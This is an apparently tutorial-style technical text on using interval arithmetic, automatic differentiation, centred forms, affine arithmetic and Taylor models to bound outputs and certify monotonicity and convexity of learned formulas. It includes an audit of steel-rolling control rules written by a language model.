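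Symbolic regression programs traditionally used *protected* operations to avoid errors. In the version that Pennachin and colleagues used as a baseline, 1/x returns 1 when x is exactly zero, and log x returns 0 at zero and log |x| elsewhere. This prevents a crash but leaves the pole in place. Protected division still returns 1,000 at x = 0.001, then drops to 1 at zero.

*Improving Symbolic Regression with Interval Arithmetic and Linear Scaling* replaced this approach. Keijzer's program used ordinary division and logarithms and relied on its interval check to reject faulty candidates. It also rescaled each remaining candidate with the multiplier and offset that best fitted the data. Pennachin and colleagues report that this combination greatly reduced overfitting in Keijzer's tests and improved the fit to the training data. In their own experiments, neither intervals nor rescaling gave reliable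 results alone, so the improvement can't be attributed entirely to the intervals.

They also describe a later use of Keijzer's method to estimate phytoplankton concentration in the ocean from satellite measurements. Using intervals made the fit to the training data slightly worse but prevented extreme overfitting on the validation data. Without intervals, some runs always overfitted severely.

Keijzer's check rejects a formula only after the search has built it. In *Interval Arithmetic and Interval-Aware Operators for Genetic Programming*, Dick (2017) found that invalid formulas therefore still enter the population. Dick changed how the search builds new formulas so that fewer of them would be invalid.

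### Checking control rules written by a language model

The same method can bound the outputs of a short computer program. In *From Language Models to Control Policies*, the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote control rules for hot steel rolling, which thins a heated slab by passing it repeatedly between rollers. Each rule is a Python function that takes ten inputs, including the slab's thickness, temperature and grain size, and returns the thickness reduction, waiting time and rolling speed for the next pass.

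Before anyone uses a rule, an audit program checks whether these three outputs stay within their permitted ranges. It parses the rule's code into a syntax tree, which is like an expression tree but also includes assignments and if/else statements. Then, without running the rule, it computes an interval for every intermediate variable. For each if/else statement, it takes an interval that covers the results of both branches.

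For example, the best rule the search found must set a waiting time between 1 and 120 seconds. The slab's temperature lies in [800, 1523] kelvin and its target in [1073, 1273], so the temperature error lies in [−473, 450]. If the error exceeds 25, the rule subtracts 25, divides by 125, clips the result to [0, 1], multiplies by 35 and adds 5. The interval is [−3.984, 3.4] before clipping and [0, 1] after, so the waiting time lies in [5, 40]. In the other branch, the waiting time is 1 second. The interval covering both branches is [1, 40], which proves that the waiting time is always within its limits. This interval includes values the rule never produces, such as 3 seconds, but they don't affect the proof.

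The thickness reduction is harder to bound. The rule outputs it as 0 to 500 steps of 0.1 mm. For a finishing pass, the rule multiplies the remaining thickness in millimetres by 10 and rounds the result. The remaining thickness lies in [−10, 105] mm, which gives [−100, 1050] steps. The rule runs this line only if the remaining thickness is positive and no more than the largest reduction allowed. An analysis that ignores this condition when combining the branches cannot confirm the limits, even though the line's output always stays within them.

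When the audit finds no bound for an output, it leaves the interval unbounded and reports a warning instead of an error. An earlier version crashed on two rules because it tried to convert an unbounded interval to a whole number. The interval analysis did not confirm the limits on the thickness reduction for 55% of the 174 rules. Another part of the audit found divisions with no guard against zero in 45% of the rules.

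Many of the 55% are probably false alarms. A theorem prover showed that every reduction on the list of allowed actions is non-negative and within the mill's limit of at most 50 mm, or 500 steps. The audit then tested each rule on 207 inputs, and no rule broke either limit. These tests don't prove that a rule always chooses an allowed action, so the interval check's verdict on those rules remains undecided.

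## Bounding partial derivatives to certify monotonicity and convexity

The method for bounding outputs can also bound partial derivatives. To test a monotonicity constraint, a program computes an interval that encloses ∂f/∂xᵢ and checks the signs of its endpoints.

### Why the sign of the slope is enough

Take two points of the box that differ only in xᵢ, which equals p at the first point and a larger number q at the second. With the other inputs fixed, f becomes a function g of xᵢ alone. By the mean value theorem, there is a number t between p and q for which

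g(q) − g(p) = g′(t)·(q − p).

The point with xᵢ = t is also in the box, and g′(t) is the partial derivative there. If the partial derivative is zero or more throughout the box, neither factor on the right is negative, so g(q) ≥ g(p). By the same equation, if the derivative's enclosure is [m, M], raising xᵢ by one unit changes the output by at least m and at most M.

The proof requires f to be defined and differentiable all the way from p to q. The function −1/x has derivative 1/x², and on [−1, 1] interval arithmetic that skips the undefined point x = 0 returns [1, ∞) for that derivative. A comparison with zero would pass, but the function is not increasing on [−1, 1], since it equals 1 at x = −1 and −1 at x = 1. A program must therefore confirm that f itself is defined on the whole box before relying on the derivative's sign, for example by checking the decoration on the interval result for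 f.

### Functions with kinks and jumps

The function max(0, z) has slope 0 for negative z and slope 1 for positive z, but no derivative at z = 0. The proof still works if f is continuous and has only finitely many kinks on the segment from p to q. We can split the segment at the kinks, apply the mean value theorem to each piece and add the changes, none of which is negative.

At the kink, a program can use the *Clarke derivative*, which collects the slopes arbitrarily close to the point and fills in the values between them. For max(0, z) at zero, this gives the interval [0, 1]. *Tight Remainder-Form Decomposition Functions with Applications to Constrained Reachability* (Khajenejad and Yong, 2021) proves the monotonicity result directly for Clarke derivatives, so the number of kinks doesn't matter.

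*A Dual Number Abstraction for Static Analysis of Clarke Jacobians* (Laurel, Yang et al., 2022) turns this into an interval rule. If the two arguments of a min or max have overlapping intervals, either could be selected, so the slope's interval must cover the slopes of both. In one example, the contrast of an image changes by an amount α in [0, 0.1], and a pixel of brightness 0.95 becomes min(1, (0.95 − 0.5α)/(1 − α)). The quotient lies in [0.9, 1.05] and its slope in [0.4, 0.62]. Because the quotient's interval contains 1, the rule must also include the slope of the constant 1, which is 0. The slope of the minimum therefore lies in [0, 0.62], which proves that the pixel never gets darker as α rises.

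This enclosure is wider than necessary. The quotient reaches 1 only at α = 0.1, and until then its slope is between 0.45 and 0.56. Because the quotient's enclosure extends above 1, the program has to include a slope of 0 that doesn't occur inside the interval.

Jumps are more serious than kinks. A function that equals x up to x = 1 and x − 5 beyond it has slope 1 on both sides of the jump but drops by 5 there. Laurel and colleagues therefore require the two branches of an if/else statement to agree where the condition switches. No algorithm can decide this for every program, so they leave the check to the programmer or a separate analysis. The steel-rolling rule described earlier violates this requirement because its waiting time jumps from 1 to 5 seconds when the temperature error passes 25, so slopes alone cannot show whether the rule is monotonic.

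### Differentiating the formula first

One way to enclose a derivative is to work out its formula and evaluate that formula on intervals. Haider and colleagues do this in their symbolic regression program. They allow only differentiable operations in the search, so the program can differentiate any candidate's expression tree by the ordinary rules.

For f = x·exp(−y) on [1, 3] × [0, 1], the derivatives are

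- ∂f/∂x = exp(−y), which lies in [0.368, 1]
- ∂f/∂y = −x·exp(−y), which lies in [−3, −0.368].

The function therefore rises with x and falls with y everywhere in the box. Both enclosures are exact, apart from rounding, because no variable occurs twice in either formula.

Differentiation sometimes removes a repeated occurrence of a variable. *Hybridization of interval methods and evolutionary algorithms for solving difficult optimization problems* (2020) gives the example x + 2·cos x on [3, 6], where x appears twice. The derivative, 1 − 2·sin x, contains x only once. On this interval sin x lies in [−1, 0.142], so the derivative lies in about [0.717, 3] and the function is increasing.

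More often the derivative is longer than the original formula. For example, the product rule turns a product of ten factors that all contain x into a sum of ten terms with ten factors each. Formulas with if/else statements are also awkward, because computer algebra systems often can't produce a single expression for the derivative.

### A form with a ready-made derivative

Some learned functions have a fixed form whose derivative is known in advance. Kronberger and colleagues tested one such method, the Interaction-Transformation Evolutionary Algorithm, which searches only for functions of the form

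f(x) = Σᵢ wᵢ·tᵢ(pᵢ(x)), where pᵢ(x) = Πⱼ xⱼ^kᵢⱼ.

Each term multiplies powers of the inputs together, applies a one-variable function tᵢ such as log or sine, and multiplies the result by a weight wᵢ. By the chain rule,

∂f/∂xⱼ = Σᵢ wᵢ·tᵢ′(pᵢ(x))·kᵢⱼ·pᵢ(x)/xⱼ.

The division by xⱼ fails if the box includes xⱼ = 0. For the term x², the formula gives 2·x²/x, which is undefined at zero although the derivative, 2x, is not. A program can avoid this by subtracting one from the exponent instead of dividing, which also gives tighter bounds. For x in [1, 2], dividing the interval of x² by that of x gives [0.5, 4], although x²/x equals x and so lies in [1, 2].

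If all the inputs are positive and tᵢ is an increasing function, such as exp, log or √, then term i rises with xⱼ when wᵢ·kᵢⱼ is positive and falls when it is negative. For example, 2·log(x²y) + 3·√(xy) rises with both inputs. Interval arithmetic is needed only if some terms rise and others fall, or if a function such as sine changes direction.

The running example, x³ − 3x² + 4x, also has this form, with tᵢ(p) = p, weights 1, −3 and 4, and powers 3, 2 and 1. As x increases, the middle term falls and the other two rise, so the signs of the weights alone don't determine whether the function increases.

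### Automatic differentiation on intervals

The second way to enclose a derivative is *automatic differentiation*, which applies the chain rule to each operation as a program evaluates f, so the derivative's formula doesn't have to be written out. It normally gives the derivative at one point, but replacing the numbers with intervals gives bounds on it over the whole box.

In *forward mode*, every quantity carries its value and its derivative with respect to one chosen input. Laurel and colleagues call this pair a dual interval when both parts are intervals. The rules for combining pairs come from calculus:

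| Operation | Value | Derivative |
|---|---|---|
| u + v | u + v | u′ + v′ |
| u·v | u·v | u·v′ + v·u′ |
| u/v | u/v | (v·u′ − u·v′)/v² |
| g(u) | g(u) | g′(u)·u′ |

The chosen input starts with derivative 1, and all other inputs and constants start with 0. For x·exp(−y) on [1, 3] × [0, 1], one pass for each input gives:

| Step | Value | Derivative in x | Derivative in y |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | [1, 3] | 1 | 0 |
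| y | [0, 1] | 0 | 1 |
| a = −y | [−1, 0] | 0 | −1 |
| b = exp a | [0.368, 1] | 0 | [−1, −0.368] |
| f = x·b | [0.368, 3] | [0.368, 1] | [−3, −0.368] |

In the last row, the derivative in x is x·0 + b·1, which is the interval of b. The derivative in y is x·b′ + b·0, or [1, 3] times [−1, −0.368].

Programmers rarely have to code this for each function. With *Moore* (2018), an interval library for C++, a user writes the function once as a template, and a companion library evaluates it on value-derivative pairs.

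*Reverse mode* first computes and stores the values in the second column. It then works backwards from the output, finding the derivative of f with respect to each intermediate quantity:

1. The derivative of f with respect to itself is 1.
2. Since f = x·b, the derivative with respect to x is b, in [0.368, 1], and the derivative with respect to b is x, in [1, 3].
3. Since b = exp a, the derivative with respect to a is [1, 3]·[0.368, 1] = [0.368, 3].
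4. Since a = −y, the derivative with respect to y is [−3, −0.368].

If an input occurs several times in the formula, reverse mode adds the contributions from all its occurrences. In cos²(x) − xy, for example, x contributes −2·cos x·sin x through the first term and −y through the second. For x in [0.9, 1] and y in [2.9, 3.1], *Hybridization of interval methods and evolutionary algorithms for solving difficult optimization problems* reports that their sum lies in [−4.15, −3.74]. The derivative in y is −x, which lies in [−1, −0.9]. Both derivatives are negative, so the function falls as either input rises on this box.

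Both modes are sound, but they can give different bounds because they add and multiply in different orders. Suppose a formula computes 3u − 2u, where the slope of u lies in [1, 2]. Forward mode computes [3, 6] − [2, 4] = [−1, 4], which cannot certify that the formula increases. Reverse mode first finds the slope with respect to u, which is 3 − 2 = 1, and then multiplies it by [1, 2] to get [1, 2]. Forward mode gives the tighter bound for g(3x − 2x), where the slope of g lies in [1, 2]. A program can run both modes and intersect their enclosures, because the true slopes lie in both.

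### Cost with many inputs

Forward mode finds the derivative for one input at a time, so computing all n derivatives of a formula with n inputs and e operations takes a number of steps proportional to n·e. *Denotationally Correct, Purely Functional, Efficient Reverse-mode Automatic Differentiation* (2022) explains that reverse mode avoids these repeated passes by applying the chain rule in the opposite order. One forward evaluation and one backward pass give all n derivatives, so the work is proportional to e alone, but the program must keep the intermediate intervals in memory until the backward pass.

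The number of constrained inputs matters more than the total number of inputs. The COMPAS model has 13 inputs but only four monotonicity constraints, so forward mode would need four passes. The friction model has only three inputs, so either mode would take little compute. Laurel and colleagues chose forward mode because they wanted the effect of one or a few settings, such as contrast, on a whole network. Reverse mode suits functions with many inputs and few outputs. In *Towards Sobolev Pruning*, Kichler, Afghan and Naumann (2023) used it to decide which parts of a neural network to remove.

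### Convexity in one input

A function f is convex in xᵢ if its slope ∂f/∂xᵢ is nondecreasing in xᵢ. Applying the monotonicity proof to this slope shows that f is convex in xᵢ if ∂²f/∂xᵢ² ≥ 0 throughout the box.

In the running example, the second derivative 6x − 6 has the enclosure [0, 6] on [1, 2], which certifies convexity there. On [0, 2] the enclosure is [−6, 6], and the function is not convex because its second derivative is −6 at x = 0.

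Forward mode can enclose second derivatives if each quantity carries three intervals, for its value, first derivative and second derivative. *Data, Numbers, and Geometry* (2026) does this for a neural network. The additional rules are

- (u·v)″ = u″·v + 2·u′·v′ + u·v″
- g(u)″ = g″(u)·(u′)² + g′(u)·u″.

For x·exp(−y), the second rule gives [0.368, 1] for the second derivative of exp(−y) in y. Multiplying by x gives [0.368, 3], so the function is convex in y. Its second derivative in x is zero, so it is convex in x too.

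This test requires a continuous first derivative. The function −|x| has second derivative zero everywhere except at x = 0, where its slope drops from 1 to −1, so it isn't convex. For functions with kinks, a program must also check that the slope doesn't drop at any of them.

Bounds tend to loosen with each differentiation. Laurel, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *A General Construction for Abstract Interpretation*, compared intervals with zonotopes, shapes that can represent linear dependencies between quantities. The zonotope bounds were up to 4.76 times more precise for first derivatives and up to 6.98 times more precise for second derivatives.

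### Joint convexity

Like xy, the function x·exp(−y) is convex in each input but not jointly convex. Its values at (1, 0) and (2, 1) are 1 and about 0.736, which average about 0.868. At the midpoint, (1.5, 0.5), it equals about 0.910, but a jointly convex function cannot exceed the average there.

Joint convexity depends on the *Hessian*, the matrix H of all second derivatives, where Hᵢⱼ = ∂²f/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ. Moving in a direction with components dᵢ, the function has second derivative

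Σᵢ Σⱼ Hᵢⱼ·dᵢ·dⱼ.

A twice continuously differentiable function with Hessian H is jointly convex on the box exactly when the sum of Hᵢⱼvᵢvⱼ over all i and j is zero or more for every direction v at every point. For xy, the diagonal entries of H are 0 and the other two are 1, so the direction (1, −1) gives −2 and xy is not jointly convex.

Interval arithmetic can enclose each entry of H, but checking every direction takes another step. A test based on Gershgorin's theorem, which bounds a matrix's eigenvalues from its rows, looks at one row at a time:

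1. Take the lower limit of the diagonal entry Hᵢᵢ.
2. Subtract the largest absolute value that each other entry in the row can have.
3. If the result is zero or more for every row, certify joint convexity.

The test works because 2·|dᵢ·dⱼ| is never more than dᵢ² + dⱼ². The off-diagonal entries can therefore lower the sum by at most Σᵢ dᵢ²·Σⱼ≠ᵢ |Hᵢⱼ|, and the diagonal entries add at least that much if every row passes. *INTHOP* (2025), an optimisation method that uses interval Hessians, reports that this calculation takes on the order of n² operations for n inputs, once the entries have bounds.

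Rescaling the inputs can make the test succeed. Hladík (2013), in *On the Efficient Gerschgorin Inclusion Usage in the Global Optimization αBB Method*, multiplies each off-diagonal entry Hᵢⱼ by sⱼ/sᵢ, where the s values are positive numbers the user chooses. This amounts to changing the units of the inputs, which doesn't affect convexity.

One of Hladík's functions is 5xy² + (100/3)x³ − (7/6)y³. Its Hessian has diagonal entries 200x and 10x − 7y, and both off-diagonal entries are 10y. With x and y in [1, 2], the second diagonal entry equals −4 at (1, 2), so the function isn't convex on that box. Narrowing x to [1.8, 2] puts the diagonal entries in [360, 400] and [4, 13] and the off-diagonal entries in [10, 20]. Subtracting the largest off-diagonal value from the smallest diagonal value gives 360 − 20 = 340 in the first row but 4 − 20 = −16 in the second, so the unscaled test fails. Multiplying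 the off-diagonal bound in row i and column j by sⱼ/sᵢ, with s = (0.1, 1), gives 360 − 200 = 160 and 4 − 2 = 2. Both are positive, which proves joint convexity on the narrower box.

Some convex functions fail the test with every scaling. The function (x + y + z)² is convex, and every entry of its Hessian is 2. It would pass only if each scale factor were at least the sum of the other two, which is impossible for three positive numbers.

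### Exact output ranges from the endpoints

Certifying monotonicity also helps with checking output limits. If a program has certified whether f increases or decreases in each input over a box, it can find the exact output range by evaluating f at two corners. The minimum is at the corner where every input in which f increases has its lowest value and every input in which f decreases has its highest, and the maximum is at the opposite corner.

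As before, the proof changes one input at a time, and the output never rises on the way from any point to the minimum corner. Since f is continuous, it also takes every value between the minimum and the maximum. For x·exp(−y), the minimum is at the corner (1, 1) and the maximum is at (3, 0).

Khajenejad and Yong state a version of this rule that evaluates the function at every corner. A box with 13 inputs has 8,192 corners, but the signs of the derivatives identify the two where the function reaches its minimum and maximum.

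The rule still helps if only some inputs have a certified direction. The program fixes those inputs at the appropriate endpoints and leaves the others as intervals. *Hybridization of interval methods and evolutionary algorithms for solving difficult optimization problems* applies this to the function −x₁² + x₁x₂ + x₂x₃ − 3x₃ on [6, 8] × [2, 4] × [7, 15]. The natural interval extension gives [−83, 35]. The derivatives lie in [−14, −8] for x₁, [13, 23] for x₂ and [−1, 1] for x₃, so only the first two inputs have a certified direction. Setting x₁ = 8 and x₂ = 2 for the lower limit, and x₁ = 6 and x₂ = 4 for the upper limit, narrows the enclosure to [−79, 27].

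Recomputing the derivatives after fixing these inputs can certify monotonicity in more inputs. The derivative in x₃ is x₂ − 3, which equals −1 when x₂ = 2 and 1 when x₂ = 4. The function's minimum and maximum therefore both occur at x₃ = 15, and the enclosure shrinks to the exact range, [−63, 3].

### The running example

The derivative of the running example is f′(x) = 3x² − 6x + 4. On [0, 2], both 3x² and 6x lie in [0, 12], so interval arithmetic gives

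[0, 12] − [0, 12] + 4 = **[−8, 16]**.

The true range is [1, 4], so the enclosure is eight times too wide. Its lower limit would require x to be 0 in the first term and 2 in the second at the same time. The program cannot certify that the function never decreases, and it cannot find a counterexample because none exists, so it leaves monotonicity undecided.

This also leaves the output limits undecided. If the program could certify monotonicity, the endpoint rule would replace the output enclosure [−12, 16] with [f(0), f(2)] = [0, 4], which would prove both limits. A tight enough bound on f′ would therefore settle all three constraints.

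## Why bounds come out too wide and how to tighten them

All three constraints on the running example are still undecided because the enclosure of its derivative, 3x² − 6x + 4, came out as [−8, 16] on [0, 2] instead of the true range, [1, 4].

### The dependency problem

The expression x − x is always zero, but for x in [2, 5] interval subtraction gives [2 − 5, 5 − 2] = [−3, 3]. *An Introduction to Affine Arithmetic* (Stolfi and de Figueiredo, 2003) explains that the subtraction routine receives only two intervals, which could equally belong to two independent quantities with the same range. The result is exact for x − y with both variables in [2, 5] but too wide for x − x. Interval arithmetic treats repeated occurrences of a variable as independent, which is known as the *dependency problem*.

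On a narrow interval, how much the enclosure overestimates the true range depends on whether the occurrences of a variable push the output in the same direction. In x(10 − x) near x = 4, raising only the first x changes the product at a rate of 6, and raising only the second changes it at a rate of −4. The true slope is 6 − 4 = 2, but the enclosure widens at a rate of 6 + 4 = 10, because interval arithmetic treats the two occurrences as independent and allows for the worst case of each. Stolfi and de Figueiredo calculate that on [3, 5] the enclosure is [15, 35] and the true range is [21, 25]. On [3.9, 4.1] the enclosure is [23.01, 25.01] and the true range is [23.79, 24.19], so the enclosure is still five times as wide.

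In 3x² − 6x + 4, the term 3x² has slope 6x and the term −6x has slope −6. These cancel at x = 1, the middle of the box, so the true slope there is zero. Interval arithmetic adds their magnitudes instead, so the enclosure widens 12 times as fast as the box.

### Non-linear terms, wide boxes and repeated steps

If all the terms were linear, collecting them would remove the excess width, since 5x − 3x = 2x. The terms 3x² and 6x in 3x² − 6x + 4 can't be collected this way. On [0, 2] both have the range [0, 12], but on [0, 10] their ranges are [0, 300] and [0, 60]. The enclosure on this wider box is [−56, 304] and the true range is [1, 244], so the excess width grows from 21 to 117.

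Repeating a calculation can multiply the excess width. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (2026) gives an example from a recurrent network, which feeds each result back in as the next input. Each step replaces the state h with a(h)·h + u. Near h = 1, the factor a(h) is 0.9 and decreases as h rises, which contributes −0.27 to the slope of the update. A small error in h therefore shrinks to 0.9 − 0.27 = 0.63 of its size at each step, while the interval's width grows by a factor of 0.9 + 0.27 = 1.17. After ten steps with u fixed, the true error is about 1% of its original size, but the interval is nearly five times as wide.

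Bounds can also become too wide over several steps, even when no variable occurs twice in any single step. Rotating a square by 45° gives a diamond, and the smallest upright box around the diamond is √2 times as wide as the square. Eight such rotations return the square to its original position, but enclosing the result in an upright box each time leaves a box 16 times as wide. *InTAct* (2025) describes this *wrapping effect* in neural networks, where intervals pass through one layer after another. *Taylor forms* (Neumaier, 2002) analyses the rotation example and classes wrapping as a form of dependence. The diamond's two coordinates depend on the same two inputs, and the box discards that connection.

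### Rewriting the formula

Rewriting the expression is usually the remedy that needs the least computation, because it adds little or nothing to the interval calculation. A polynomial can be written in nested form (Horner form). *A Dataset of Nonlinear Equations for Subdivision* (2026) describes this form as often giving tighter enclosures. The running example's derivative becomes x(3x − 6) + 4. On [0, 2], 3x − 6 lies in [−6, 0], x(3x − 6) in [−12, 0] and the whole expression in [−8, 4]. The upper limit is now exact, but the lower limit hasn't changed.

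Taking out a common factor helps because X·(Y + Z) always lies inside X·Y + X·Z for intervals X, Y and Z. Neumaier (2015), in *Improving interval enclosures*, lists this rule among the standard ways to tighten bounds. Factoring can widen the bounds if it breaks up a power. On [−1, 1], x² + x gives [−1, 2], while x(x + 1) gives [−2, 2] because the calculation no longer uses the fact that x² is never negative.

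Completing the square leaves only one occurrence of x:

3x² − 6x + 4 = 3(x − 1)² + 1.

On [0, 2], x − 1 lies in [−1, 1], its square lies in [0, 1], and the whole expression lies in [1, 4], which is the exact range. Because its lower limit is above zero, this range certifies that the running example never decreases. The endpoint rule then gives the output range [0, 4], so all three constraints are now certified.

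The same step gives exact bounds for any quadratic in one variable, since ax² + bx + c = a(x + b/(2a))² + c − b²/(4a). In polynomials of higher degree, x usually still appears more than once, but shifting the variable may help. The running example equals (x − 1)³ + (x − 1) + 2. Both terms containing x increase with x, so the natural interval extension gives the exact range, [−1, 1] + [−1, 1] + 2 = [0, 4], without derivatives.

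Rewriting a formula so that each variable occurs only once can also tighten the bounds when there are several inputs. With x and y in [1, 2], interval arithmetic gives [−0.5, 0.5] for (x − y)/(x + y). Neumaier rewrites the formula as 1 − 2/(1 + x/y), which gives the exact range, about [−0.333, 0.333].

Multiplying out brackets can instead widen the bounds. On [−0.5, 0.5], (1 + x)⁴ has the exact enclosure [0.0625, 5.0625]. Expanding it and evaluating the result in nested form gives [−3.0625, 5.0625]. A program that automatically expands formulas before checking them could therefore fail to prove a constraint that it could have proved from the original formula.

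### Centred forms

A *centred form* starts from the function's value at one point c and bounds how far the function can move away from it. The best-known version is the *mean value form*. For a function g on an interval X, it is

g(c) + G′(X)·(X − c),

where G′(X) is an enclosure of the derivative of g. The mean value theorem guarantees that this interval contains every value of g on X. With several inputs, the program adds one such product for each input.

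Let g be the derivative we need to bound, 3x² − 6x + 4, and let c = 1. Then g(1) = 1, and its derivative, 6x − 6, lies in [−6, 6]. Since x − 1 lies in [−1, 1], the mean value form gives 1 + [−6, 6] · [−1, 1] = [−5, 7]. This is half as wide as the natural extension's enclosure, but it still doesn't prove that g is never negative.

A tighter version replaces the derivative with the *slope* from c to x, (g(x) − g(c))/(x − c). Here the slope simplifies to 3x − 3, which lies in [−3, 3], so the enclosure shrinks to [−2, 4]. The enclosure is tighter because the slope's range covers only the average steepness between c and each x, while the derivative's range covers the steepness at every point of the interval.

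Neumaier recommends the *bicentred form*, which uses one centre for the lower limit and another for the upper. For 4x³ − 12x on [−2, 2], the natural extension gives [−56, 56]. Using the two endpoints as centres gives the exact range, [−8, 8], even though the function rises, falls and rises again. The bicentred form typically takes about six times as much computation as a plain interval evaluation.

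### How quickly the excess shrinks

The advantage of centred forms grows as the box gets smaller. A method has *order* s if its excess width is at most a constant times wˢ for every sufficiently small box of width w in a given region. The natural extension normally has order 1, so halving the box roughly halves the excess. Centred forms have order 2, so halving the box roughly quarters it. For 3x² − 6x + 4 on shrinking intervals around x = 1, the calculation gives:

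| Interval | Natural extension | Excess width | Mean value form | Excess width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [0, 2] | [−8, 16] | 21 | [−5, 7] | 9 |
| [0.5, 1.5] | [−4.25, 7.75] | 11.25 | [−0.5, 2.5] | 2.25 |
| [0.75, 1.25] | [−1.81, 4.19] | 5.81 | [0.625, 1.375] | 0.56 |
| [0.875, 1.125] | [−0.45, 2.55] | 2.95 | [0.91, 1.09] | 0.14 |

The mean value form certifies that the function is positive on [0.75, 1.25], while the natural extension can't do so even on an interval half as wide. Cutting a box into pieces therefore tightens the bounds faster with a centred form.

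On every row, however, the mean value form is four times as wide as the true range. Neumaier explains that this happens near stationary points, where the function's gradient is zero. The true range there shrinks with the square of the box's width, just as the excess does. The excess matters a great deal when the function's minimum only just satisfies the constraint, but little when the function is well clear of its limit.

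Alefeld and Lohner (1985) show in *On Higher Order Centered Forms* that if a one-variable function can be written as f(c) + (x − c)ⁿ·h(x), an interval form based on this expression has order n + 1. For example, the completed square 1 + (x − 1)²·3 has n = 2, which gives order 3. Neumaier notes that achieving order 3 in general is NP-hard for functions of many inputs, so practical methods mostly stop at order 2.

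### Combining enclosures

A program can intersect the enclosures from different forms, just as it can with the two modes of automatic differentiation. The nested form gave [−8, 4] and the mean value form gave [−5, 7], so their intersection is [−5, 4].

The intersection is still not enough to prove monotonicity, but it could prove a two-sided limit. If the running example's slope had to stay between −6 and 6, the nested form would prove only the upper limit and the mean value form only the lower one, so together they would prove both. If the intersection is empty for a function defined on the whole box, at least one of the calculations contains a mistake.

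### Affine arithmetic

*Affine arithmetic* records which inputs a quantity depends on, as well as how far it can vary. It represents each quantity by an affine form,

x₀ + x₁ε₁ + … + xₙεₙ.

Here x₀ is the central value, each symbol εᵢ varies between −1 and 1 to represent an independent source of uncertainty, and the coefficient xᵢ gives the size of that source's effect. Quantities that depend on the same input share a symbol. To turn a form back into an interval, a program adds the absolute values of x₁ to xₙ and extends the interval by that total on either side of x₀.

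Addition, subtraction and multiplication by a constant work directly on the coefficients, so subtracting a form from itself gives exactly zero. Multiplying two forms also produces terms such as ε₁ε₂, which aren't linear. The generic rule replaces all of these terms with one new symbol, whose coefficient is the sum of the absolute values of the first form's coefficients, multiplied by the same sum for the second form.

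For 3x² − 6x + 4 on [0, 2], the steps are:

1. The input is x = 1 + ε₁.
2. The product x·x is 1 + 2ε₁ + ε₁², which the generic rule turns into 1 + 2ε₁ + ε₂.
3. Multiplying by 3 gives 3 + 6ε₁ + 3ε₂.
4. Subtracting 6x = 6 + 6ε₁ and adding 4 gives 1 + 3ε₂.

The ε₁ terms cancel in the last step, which would not happen with ordinary intervals, and the result is **[−2, 4]**. This range fails to prove monotonicity only because the generic rule allows ε₂ to be negative, even though it stands for the square ε₁². A dedicated squaring rule uses the fact that ε₁² lies in [0, 1] and replaces it with 0.5 + 0.5ε₂. The final form becomes 2.5 + 1.5ε₂, which gives the exact range, **[1, 4]**, and proves monotonicity.

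De Figueiredo and Stolfi (2002), in *Affine Arithmetic*, warn that a naive implementation of affine arithmetic overestimates squares. On [−2, 2], the generic multiplication rule bounds x·x by [−4, 4], no better than interval multiplication. In the earlier example 1/(1 + x·x), the bound on the denominator would therefore still contain zero.

For a curved function such as a square root, the program approximates the function with a straight line and adds a symbol for the largest error. Stolfi and de Figueiredo approximate √x on [0.25, 1.75] by 0.5486x + 0.4093, with an error of at most 0.0466. Converted to an interval, this gives about [0.50, 1.42], which is wider than the true range of [0.5, 1.32]. But the affine form keeps the result's dependence on x, which can narrow the bounds later in the formula.

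Affine arithmetic can give wider bounds than interval arithmetic when the inputs are independent, because there are no shared terms to cancel. Pennachin and colleagues consider x·y with two independent inputs in [2, 8]. Interval arithmetic gives the exact lower limit of 4, but the generic affine product gives −14. A program relying on the affine bound alone would reject log(x·y), even though it is valid for all these inputs. They therefore compute interval bounds alongside the affine form and keep the tighter limit at each non-linear operation.

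An operation on affine forms with n symbols takes about n times as much work as an interval operation, and each non-linear step normally adds another symbol. Pennachin and colleagues combined all the added symbols into one error term per form, so the length of a form depended only on the number of inputs. Affine arithmetic is most useful for long formulas that repeat their inputs often and are close to linear over the box. Some neural-network verifiers also use it. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) describes it as the basis of zonotope methods.

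### The 2010 comparison in symbolic regression

Pennachin and colleagues compared affine arithmetic with interval arithmetic on the 15 symbolic regression problems that Keijzer had used. They ran each of four search programs 150 times per problem. The first, the baseline, used protected operations. The second used intervals to reject candidates that might contain an asymptote, and the third used affine forms to do the same. The fourth also used affine forms to reject candidates whose output could go below the lowest training output or above the highest by more than half the distance between them.

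A run counted as overfitted if its final formula predicted the test data less accurately than predicting their average every time. Over the 15 problems, the published rates average 42% for the baseline, 4.3% for intervals, 4.4% for affine forms and 0.3% for affine forms with the output limit. On the hardest problem, 6·sin x·cos y, the rates were 98%, 33%, 43% and 4%, in the same order.

Replacing intervals with affine forms therefore made almost no difference by this measure when the program checked only for asymptotes. The improvement came with the output limit. Pennachin and colleagues considered interval bounds too wide for checking such a limit, but they didn't test intervals with it, so we don't know how much of the improvement required affine arithmetic. However, on one problem, the limit raised the average training error from 48% to 72% of the outputs' standard deviation.

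### Taylor models

A *Taylor model* extends the idea from straight lines to polynomials. It pairs a polynomial P in x − c, where c is a central point, with an error interval that contains f − P throughout the box. To add two models, a program adds their polynomials and their error intervals. To multiply them, it multiplies the polynomials, keeps the terms up to a chosen degree and adds bounds on everything else to the error interval.

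With degree 2 and centre x = 1, the running example's derivative becomes 1 + 3s², where s = x − 1, with no error term. Evaluating this for s in [−1, 1] with the squaring rule gives [1, 4]. In general, the program still has to bound the polynomial, which can bring back the dependency problem.

Taylor models are most valuable when large terms cancel. Neumaier gives the expression

1/(1 + x) + 1/(1 − x) − 2/(1 − x²),

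which is zero wherever it is defined. For x in [−0.1, 0.1], the natural extension gives about [−0.20, 0.22], and a centred form with slopes gives [−0.04, 0.04]. A Taylor form of degree 3 gives about [−0.0002, 0.0002], because the polynomial parts cancel exactly and only tiny error terms remain.

Without such cancellation, a Taylor form can be only slightly tighter than a centred form. For 1/(1 − x) − 1/(2 − x) on the same interval, the natural extension is about 66% wider than the true range, a centred form about 15% wider, and a Taylor form of degree 3 about 6% wider.

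The number of coefficients rises quickly with the number of inputs. A full polynomial of degree 3 has 20 coefficients with the three inputs of the friction model and 560 with the 13 inputs of the COMPAS model. Neumaier reports that on one planetary-motion problem, a Taylor-model program was over 1,000 times slower than an older interval solver but about 10,000 times more accurate. Neumaier recommends Taylor forms for complicated functions whose inputs vary by up to a few percent, and sometimes more, but shape constraints usually cover much wider boxes.

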